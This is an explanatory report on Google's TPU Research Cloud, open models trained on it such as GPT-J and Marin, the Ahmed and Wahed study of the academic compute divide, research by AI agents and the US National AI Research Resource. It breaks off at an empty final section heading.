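# Google's TPU Research Cloud and the debate over compute for academic and AI safety research

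## Google's TPU Research Cloud and the language models trained on it

Since 2017, Google's TPU Research Cloud (TRC) has given researchers free access to AI chips on condition that they share the resulting work. Its users include university labs, companies, hobbyists and at least one school pupil. Work on some well-known open language models began on its hardware.

Interest in schemes like this has grown because AI research has become so expensive. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed called the gap in access to computing power between large firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide". The US government has since set up a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for researchers and teachers, and some people who work on AI safety want computing power reserved for them. TRC is a private company's response to the same shortage. It has run long enough to show what people do with free computing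 power, including one project that its creator reconsidered.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study an AI model. Researchers measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A chip rated at one teraflop does a trillion of these a second, and a petaflop is a thousand times that.

A TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is Google's chip for machine learning, an alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Google connects many TPUs into a pod so that one training run can use hundreds or thousands of chips. It rents out slices of these pods through its cloud business. In a name like "v3-256", "v3" is the chip generation and "256" is the number of processor cores in the slice.

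A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training tunes them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text. Two rules of thumb give the cost:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP.
- Running the finished model takes about 2 × parameters, in FLOP, for each token.

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to 6.

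Because of the gap between the two rules, it matters who releases which models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and alter. People who download one don't pay for training, only for running it, and a student can afford to run the smaller ones.

### What Google lends, and to whom

Stone (2017) announced a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*. Each TPU could deliver up to 180 teraflops, for a total of up to 180 petaflops. Google opened the programme to people outside universities from the start and encouraged applicants with unusual backgrounds, but directed firms with proprietary projects to a separate scheme. The programme was first called the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), after Google's machine-learning software. Google later replaced "TensorFlow" with "TPU" in the name, and participants can now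 also use other software, such as PyTorch and JAX.

Anyone may apply. According to Google's *FAQ*, the company sends invitations on a rolling basis and then adds a temporary quota of free TPU time to the participant's cloud account. Participants still pay for the small virtual machine that drives the TPUs and for storing their training data, costs that Google describes as "generally minimal". In return, they must share their research in a form such as a paper, open code or a blog post, give Google detailed feedback, and follow the Google AI Principles, its published ethical rules for AI. The listed requirements do not include a review of a trained model's capabilities before its release.

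Google's *Researcher Spotlight* collects users' own descriptions of their work, which are naturally favorable. InstaDeep, a British AI company, made TRC the main infrastructure for all its research. Yang Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used it to develop score-based generative models, a method that contributed to later image generators. Ruiqi Zhong, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to know whether larger language models are better on every example or only on average. Two training runs of the same model can disagree on 8% of examples by chance, so Zhong trained each size ten times, which few academic budgets could cover, and found that the larger models really were worse on 1–4% of examples.

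It is harder to establish which chips TRC offers in 2026. The programme's home page, *TPU Research Cloud*, advertises "more than 1,000 Cloud TPU devices" and "thousands" of chips without naming a generation. The best evidence comes from Marin, an open model-building project that began at Stanford, which credits TRC with v4 and v5e chips and also used v5p in a later run. Google had launched all three by the end of 2023 and has released newer generations since. Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* describes a move from one new TPU every two years to two in a single year. TRC's users therefore probably work at least a generation behind what Google sells, though some may have newer chips than Marin did.

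A quota also doesn't guarantee access to chips. In the Google forum thread *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, the user gzhu06 complained of getting only "no capacity" when asking for a v3-256, after months in which requests had worked well. A reply advised writing to TRC support with a timeline and a list of requirements. Some of the time on offer is "preemptible", meaning that Google can take the chips back in the middle of a run.

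Through the program, Google gets feedback, researchers who know how to program its chips rather than Nvidia's, and advertising. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, presented Marin as the first fully open model built with JAX, which is Google software. Srikanth Kilaru manages products at Google, and David Hall leads Marin.

The advertised number of devices has hardly changed since 2017, but it is a poor measure of their computing power. Marin, a single project, had a v4-2048 slice for much of its work. That slice has 1,024 chips with a combined peak of about 280 petaflops, more than the entire 2017 cluster.

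The programme is still very small compared with Google's own construction. *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google's parent company raised its forecast of capital spending for the year in July. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, puts that spending at $51.4 billion in the third quarter alone, with another $63–73 billion needed in the fourth to meet the plan. As a rough comparison, 1,000 TPUs would cost $70 million for a full year at $8 an hour, the 2019 price for a third-generation device that Willison (2026) quotes. That equals about three hours of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate. TRC's real value could be several times higher, since it has newer chips and perhaps many more of them, and some of Alphabet's spending has nothing to do with AI, but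 the programme would still be small by comparison.

Google also runs a separate set of TPU research awards for 2026, with stricter eligibility rules and better terms. MIKE Lab's *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a notice from a university group to its members, lists unrestricted gifts of $25,000–100,000, cloud credits, and free access to the latest generation of TPUs. Applicants must be faculty at degree-granting universities or doctoral students with a faculty supervisor, and Google expects successful projects to produce open-source code. Under these rules, the self-taught undergraduate who benefited greatly from TRC in 2019 could not have applied alone.

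### The GPT-2 copy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released a much smaller version, known as the 117M model, but withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters because it feared that people would use it to automate misleading news stories, spam and fake accounts. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the full model. It wanted to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss when they should publish such models.

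Connor Leahy was then studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich, with no funding and no experience of TPUs. Leahy (2019) writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that whenever he ran short of hardware he told the TFRC team, and "they usually just gave me what I asked for", without a formal application. He ended up with a preemptible v3-512 slice, a more powerful machine than OpenAI had used, and trained his copy on it for about a week. At $8 an hour for each eight-core TPU, a week on that slice comes to about $86,000, although preemptible time was cheaper. Leahy spent 600–800 euros on other cloud services and worked on the project for around 200 hours. He also gave Google the feedback it asks for, including a complaint about a documented feature for linking several TPUs that had not been implemented.

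Leahy announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He argued that society would have to learn to deal with machine-written misinformation in any case, and that open access to the technology would help. After an hour-long call with three OpenAI researchers, he had a better opinion of OpenAI but still intended to release the model.

Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded Leahy to keep the model to himself. Shlegeris argued that somebody will eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers need an established habit of taking one another's safety concerns seriously, even when the concerns turn out to be wrong. He said a student who overrode OpenAI's decision would weaken that habit, whether or not this particular model could do harm.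 Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about the technology.

It then emerged that the copy was poor. In Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) he published corrected scores on three standard tests of text prediction, which he had worked out with OpenAI's help:

| Test (lower is better) | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

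Leahy estimated that the copy was less dangerous as a text generator than even the 117M model. He had used different training settings and home-made data, and mistakes in his evaluation had kept him from seeing how weak the copy was. It seems a little harsh to call withholding the model an empty gesture, as some readers did, since Leahy planned the release while he believed the model was good. He also thought that the faults were easy to fix and that even the weak copy could save someone else part of the compute needed for a strong one.

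The episode partly supports the worry about free compute. TFRC removed the largest obstacle to a student reproducing a model that its makers had chosen to withhold, and nobody at Google seems to have asked whether it should. But the student also needed know-how, which a week of access to a TPU pod did not provide.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that autumn, nine months after announcing it, having found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of the smaller versions. It did have evidence that misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrow set of texts) to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without any release, as Leahy had nearly done.

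### GPT-J and the case for release

In July 2020 Leahy and others founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who worked together on the chat platform Discord. They wanted a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which outsiders could use only through the company's paid service. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning.

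Their best-known TRC model is GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built and released in 2021. It has 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained it on 402 billion tokens with a v3-256 slice, and the run took about five weeks, as reported in InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). It performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size. By the training rule:

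6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, so the same calculation gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 22 times more than for GPT-J. This largely explains why EleutherAI looked for another donor. GPT-J's developers measured 5.4 petaflops of useful work from their TPU slice. At that speed, training GPT-J takes 31 days without interruption, and training a model on the scale of GPT-3 would take almost two years. Their software could also handle only about 40 billion parameters on third-generation TPUs. For its next model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, the group used GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud company. Phang and colleagues thank both donors.

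EleutherAI defended its releases with three arguments.

1. Important safety research requires access to large models. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity, is impossible through a paid service that returns only text. GPT-3 already existed without catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to hand out. EleutherAI set a limit here: it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.
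2. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple recipe worked if one spent enough. Several companies had already followed. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and held that such actors could not be stopped anyway.
3. Withholding models does not protect public debate. Troll farms are cheap, and the weaknesses they exploit need study and countermeasures. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody dealt with by banning it.

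The first argument has held up well, though mostly through work done outside EleutherAI. In October 2022 Phang and colleagues still described EleutherAI's own interpretability research as unpublished. Two other groups used GPT-J in research that required access to its weights. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues began to locate where models such as GPT-J store facts, and in 2022 they rewrote thousands of those facts by editing the parameters directly. Collin Burns and colleagues searched the internal activity of models including GPT-J for signs of whether a statement is true.

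GPT-J was also misused. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse, and used it to post thousands of messages there. In 2023 the security firm SlashNext reported that someone was selling criminals a tool called WormGPT, apparently built on GPT-J, which wrote convincing phishing emails. Nobody has shown that either caused large-scale harm, and criminals soon had better models. Still, these cases count against the second argument, because a free download makes a difference to a prankster or a seller of phishing software, unlike the well-funded actors who would have trained their own GPT-3. EleutherAI's case depends on such people doing little of the total damage, but it offered no data to show this.

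EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, "then just about anyone can", which was an overstatement in 2021. Five weeks on a v3-256 would have cost about $215,000 at $8 an hour per device, and Google's donation put the model within reach of volunteers.

This has become much truer since. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's average score over 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. The cost has fallen some 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The log of nanochat, Karpathy's open project for training small models, records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the run, or about 4 petaflops. One rented machine now runs at three quarters of the speed of the whole TPU slice that trained GPT-J. At the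 same speed and price, training GPT-J would take six weeks and cost about $24,000, even without any improvement in methods since 2021. Withholding a model of a given ability therefore delays people with modest budgets by a few years at most. By the same logic, a gift of compute brings such a model forward by a few years, and how much that matters depends on what the model can do.

The evidence for the third argument is thinner. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 gives it some support. Training a detector on the output of larger models made it more accurate and robust, so access did help the defence. But its detection rate of about 95% was too low to rely on alone, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

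### Marin and the limits of borrowed chips

Marin shows how much a project could do with TRC's support in 2025. Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024 as an "open lab" that publishes its data, code and failed experiments along with the finished weights. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls TRC's offer of 512 v5e cores as a dramatic jump in the project's resources. Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

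The second, Marin 32B, had 32 billion parameters, and Marin reports that the final version was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens. This implies about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly 85 times as much as GPT-J and four times as much as GPT-3. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a single researcher kept the run going over a summer, mostly while working on other things. The model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests.

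The run also illustrates the forum complaint. It began on four preemptible v5p slices, dropped to three as spare capacity ran short, and after about a tenth of its steps moved to a reserved slice of older v4 chips, where it stayed. The model became unstable partway through and needed a change of architecture. Hall concluded that Marin had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure and "whatever compute happened to be lying around".

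Marin therefore left and joined Open Athena, a non-profit that brings frontier AI methods to academia, and grew from one full-time employee to ten. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits TRC with the compute for the 8B and 32B models, but for Snowball, a later 67-billion-parameter model, it names only the chip, TPU v4. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. The newest model, with 535 billion parameters, runs on Nvidia GPUs at CoreWeave, which replaced TRC as EleutherAI's donor. This time the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori provided the money.

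*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model's main training, on 18 trillion tokens, finished on 5 November 2026. Only 23 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, so its training compute can be estimated at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 23 billion active parameters × 18 trillion tokens), only twice what Marin 32B had used on Google's chips.

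## The Ahmed and Wahed study of unequal compute

Marin reached the limits of borrowed chips even though it began at Stanford, one of the richest universities in the world. Most universities have far less money. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) concludes that the growing need for compute pushed these poorer universities out of AI research. It gives good evidence that a smaller group of institutions came to dominate AI publishing, but much weaker evidence that compute was the cause.

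### How the study works

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to recognise objects in photographs. Its makers trained it on GPUs, chips that many people then associated with video games. The result surprised most of the field. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, soon took over much of AI, and research came to need specialised hardware. Hardly anyone expected this shift, so Ahmed and Wahed treat it as a natural experiment.

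Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten are AI conferences, and the other 47 cover fields that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 or the top 50 universities in the QS world ranking.

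A plain before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of deep learning with whatever else was changing in computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore needed an estimate of what AI conferences would have looked like without deep learning. They used the generalized synthetic control method, which has four steps:

1. Find a few trends that the 47 other conferences share, such as a general rise or fall in company research.
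2. Use the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference followed those trends.
3. Project each AI conference forward from 2012, assuming that it went on following them in the same way.
4. Subtract the projected number of papers from the actual number. The difference is the estimated effect of deep learning.

In symbols, the projection for conference *i* in year *t* is:

αᵢ + ηₜ + λᵢfₜ + β × (total papers at the conference that year)

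Here αᵢ is the conference's usual level, ηₜ is the effect of the year on all conferences, fₜ stands for the shared trends, and λᵢ is how strongly this conference follows them. The last term adjusts for the size of the conference. A negative result therefore means that a group published fewer papers than expected at a conference of that size, though it may still have published more than it did in 2011.

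These are the estimates, in papers per AI conference per year:

| Group | Counting every paper with an author from the group | Splitting the credit for each paper |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
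| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Over eight years, the technology firms published 356 more papers than projected at each conference (44.5 × 8). Most of these came late, with roughly half in 2019 alone, when the firms published around 180 more papers per conference than projected.

Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for universities ranked 201–300 at 8 papers when they discuss the result, but at 14.34 in the table. The larger number is almost certainly right, since they also give 14 in their introduction and found losses of about 14 and 15 when they repeated the analysis with other rankings.

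The two columns differ in how they count joint papers. The first counts a paper by one author at Google and another at a top-50 university as a full paper for both groups. The second divides each paper equally among its authors, then divides each author's share among their employers. With the second method, the gains of the firms and the top universities fall by about half, and universities ranked 51–200 lose ground too. Joint work accounts for much of the firms' growth. Papers they wrote with universities rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers they wrote alone rose by only 8. Their partners were mostly top-50 universities.

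Ahmed and Wahed ran two kinds of placebo test, in which no effect should appear. They pretended that deep learning had transformed software engineering conferences, and then that the ImageNet surprise had come in 2009. Neither test produced a significant effect. They also repeated the university estimates with the 2011 QS ranking, which the 2012 ImageNet surprise could not have altered, and got similar results.

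Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge two main limitations. First, they looked only at top conferences. They reply that the field sets its direction there, which is fair, but we can't tell from the study whether lower-ranked universities did less AI research or published it elsewhere. Second, firms may have moved researchers into AI from other parts of computer science, which would lower company publishing at the comparison conferences and make the effect in AI look too big. Ahmed and Wahed answer that firms have generally been cutting back on published research, so their growth in AI goes against the trend. That is a good reason to think the growth is real, but the estimate could still be too high.

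### Was compute the cause?

The method shows that something about deep learning changed who publishes, but it doesn't isolate compute, because deep learning also raised demand for large datasets and for the few people who knew how to make it work. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this and describe firms hiring professors away from universities. They offer two further pieces of evidence for the role of compute in particular.

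The first is a regression using OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind the best-known AI models of each year. When that figure rose by one standard deviation, firms published about 29 more papers per AI conference and top-50 universities about 4 more, while universities ranked below 100 published slightly fewer. The compute figure is a single number per year for the entire field, so it doesn't show how much compute any firm or university had, as Ahmed and Wahed concede in a footnote. The regression also can't separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew over the same period.

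Talent is an obvious candidate. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%.

The regression also depends heavily on one year, 2019, which accounts for about 85% of all the compute in the 20-year series, according to the paper's summary statistics. The firms' lead in publishing was also largest that year. Two series that both rise sharply at the end will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

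The second piece of evidence is a comparison of the words in paper abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Firms used more deep learning terms, and both firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often. Universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about computational cost and older methods like support vector machines. This could be because their researchers couldn't get GPUs or because they were trained in the older methods, so the evidence is only suggestive.

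The compute explanation does not easily account for the success of the top universities. Ahmed and Wahed write that elite universities, like mid-tier ones, lacked compute and large datasets, yet the top 50 gained almost as much as the technology firms. They attribute this to partnerships in which firms supplied compute and data and universities supplied skilled scientists. That seems plausible. But if so, top universities differed from lower-ranked ones mainly in having people Google wanted to work with, and more chips would not have given the lower-ranked universities the same partners.

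The study doesn't measure donated compute either. Google's programme opened in 2017 and overlaps with the last three years of the data, but Ahmed and Wahed recorded where authors worked, not whose hardware they used. Comparing similar research groups with and without free chips would be a more direct test. Ahmed and Wahed nevertheless describe their results as the first concrete evidence that governments may need to intervene, and endorse the call for a national research cloud.

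### Evidence since 2020

The case for compute as a barrier is strongest for building large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied notable models in the top quarter for compute when released. Academic labs produced about 65% of them in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

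Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs like those in Karpathy's machine, running at the same speed, would take about 12 weeks to train GPT-J and 19 years to train Marin 32B. Talent alone cannot overcome that limit, but a loan from TRC can make such projects feasible.

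Besiroglu and colleagues point out that, besides money, a large training run needs engineers who can keep a cluster working, whereas a PhD student often works alone or in a small team. They also think academics are less interested than companies in small improvements to well-explored methods. Some of the decline in academics' share of large models may therefore be a choice.

Most AI research doesn't involve training a large model, and for this work the link to compute looks weaker. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. About three quarters had an academic as senior author. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number the typical academic has. Papers that used more computing power tended to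 get more citations. The team also linked GPU access to acceptance, but the only rejected or withdrawn papers it could compare were 613 from a single conference. The hardware data are also poor. Only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs they used, and among surveyed authors whose answers could be checked against a published figure, 46% had used more than they reported.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020–2023 that gave enough detail about their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had 84–90% of the total GPU power but received 27–32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. This advantage was small, and hardware explained almost none of the remaining variation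 between papers.

This does not refute Ahmed and Wahed's claim, which is about people who don't get into top conferences. Chen and colleagues looked only at papers those conferences had accepted. A shortage of GPUs could keep many researchers out and still make little difference among those who get in.

The most direct challenge comes from a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would spend the extra money first on hiring people and about a fifth on compute. They had dropped projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics and people in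 industry reported similar GPU-hours, though this measure counts an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one.

These answers are useful evidence, but they probably understate the problem. Gelles and colleagues found their academics through papers at leading AI conferences and journals, so their list left out anyone the compute divide had shut out completely. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent described choosing projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the rush into large language models that followed. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and the academics among them were the most worried of all.

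Talent and compute are also hard to separate, because people move to where the compute is. In the same survey, heavy users of compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. Some of the apparent talent shortage in universities may therefore be caused by a shortage of compute.

This suggests that a lack of compute largely keeps academics from building large models and is one of several handicaps in other AI research. Academics have responded by studying models that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers on Google's open language model BERT at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in their sample. When academics rely on these models, companies decide which ones outsiders can examine.

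Besiroglu and colleagues worry about this mainly because it could weaken scrutiny of companies' models. A tenured professor can publish an unflattering result about a company's model at less risk than the company's own staff. Academics also share their code more often. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time and all-industry teams about 49%. The sample is small, but companies also have a reason to share less, since they may lose money by helping competitors.

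### Will cheap models catch up?

Some economists of computing think the gap will shrink without intervention. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's by about 14-fold.

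The leader pulls further and further ahead in compute, but each extra unit of compute buys less. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls towards a floor in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.155. After *t* years, the gap in loss between the two developers is proportional to:

3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)

This gap is zero at the start, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. It takes about nine years to fall to half its peak, by which time the leader is spending roughly 100,000 times as much as the meek developer.

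The timing depends on the assumptions. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. Karpathy's figures for GPT-2 imply that the cost of matching a given model has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the 3.9-fold assumed here, though that is only one case. Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in real models. The best models at a fixed low price were catching up with the best overall, but the best models of a fixed size were not clearly doing so. The researchers are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from their own attempts at a task as well as from human text.

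A year later, the same MIT group narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap must close on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is so slow that going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP would add no more to the score than going from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

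They give the example of two software engineers. One gives an AI system short tasks and checks each result. Once a model's success rate is near 100%, this engineer has no use for a better one, and cheap models will reach that rate. The other engineer wants the system to work alone for as long as possible, and will always prefer the more expensive model.

Academic research includes both situations. Someone studying how language models store facts needs a reasonably good model, and cheap ones will increasingly be good enough. But researchers trying to publish the best result in a competitive field need to beat whatever the richest lab can do that year, and no ceiling will help with that. Falling costs also help people other than academics. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a talk on the same argument, Thompson notes that if small models become highly capable, both developing countries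 and cybercriminals will have better tools.

### Research by AI agents

Ahmed and Wahed wrote about compute as equipment that AI researchers needed for their experiments. In 2026 a new reason for concern about unequal compute appeared. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, can now do much of the research itself, including in fields that used to need almost no equipment.

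Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of commercial coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, and have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

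They conclude that for a given model, more computation produces more results and solves harder problems. Two equally able researchers with different budgets will then produce different amounts of work, and hiring committees will attribute the difference to the researchers themselves. As an extreme example, they describe the run in which about ten thousand OpenAI agents produced a proof, later checked by computer, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force. An outside estimate is that such a run would cost an ordinary customer between several million and about ten million dollars.

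Falling prices will help, as Gundlach and colleagues would predict, because the work a subscription paid for in 2026 will soon cost much less. But researchers compete with others working at the same time, and those with larger budgets will still be able to buy more.

The main objection comes from the experiment itself, in which Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced results faster than they could check them. A bigger budget would have left them with more unchecked results. If human review remains the bottleneck, money spent on agents will soon stop producing results that anyone can trust. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to become at least as good at reviewing as most people, in which case budgets would matter again.

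They also fear for junior researchers. A group with a fixed budget may get the most output from one experienced scientist and a lot of computation, so it may stop training students. They ask whether institutions should provide computation as a shared resource, like a library.

Lending researchers chips would only partly meet this need. The strongest agents run on models that companies sell as a service, and researchers can run only open-weight models on borrowed TPUs.

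## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government program that gives researchers computing time and credits for commercial AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, leads it. The program began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, though on a far smaller scale than its planners proposed.

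### From research cloud to operations centre

In March 2020 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a "national research cloud" to give academics the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 ordered a task force to study the idea. According to NSF, the task force had four seats each for experts from government, universities and private organisations. Li and a vice president of Google Cloud were members, as was Dan Stanzione, whose Texas Advanced Computing Center now helps run NAIRR.

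In its final report, published in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing power and data from a range of providers, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the hardware current. An independent operating body, overseen by an office at NSF, would run a single portal for users at a cost of $55–65 million a year.

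Congress never provided that money. NSF launched the pilot under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, using existing government machines and donations from companies. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed the pilot.

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas centre. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives the award as $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, and says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had mistakenly reported $35 million "annually" the year before. The call for proposals, NSF's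 *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offers a single award of up to $35 million in total. The centre gets around 12% of what the task force wanted for the operating body.

This money pays for coordination, a portal, training and user support. NSF's call rules out using it to buy or run the hardware that researchers use. That hardware comes from company donations and separate federal budgets. For example, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center $3,999,998 to keep its Bridges-2 machine running for two more years, until September 2027. NSF also helped pay for Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech opened to researchers nationwide in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). In August, NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs. These machines and programmes also serve people outside NAIRR.

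The NSF office that runs NAIRR has many other commitments. Its entire 2025 budget was $249 million, spread over about 380 awards, according to NSF slides (2026).

### The CREATE AI Act

NAIRR is still not established in law, so it depends on NSF's priorities and the funds the agency can find. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in statute. Lawmakers first introduced the bill in July 2023, according to MeriTalk, and have reintroduced it in the current Congress.

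The House Science Committee approved its version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that as costs rise, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill on 29 April, which went to the Commerce Committee. The companion bill would let NAIRR charge for access, with a free tier, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

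Neither bill appears to have reached a floor vote. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte has also put NAIRR into a draft bill with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that would override many state AI laws. That could bring NAIRR to a vote sooner, but it ties a program that almost nobody opposes to an override that many people oppose. Even if NAIRR becomes law, Congress will still have to fund it.

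### How researchers get computing time

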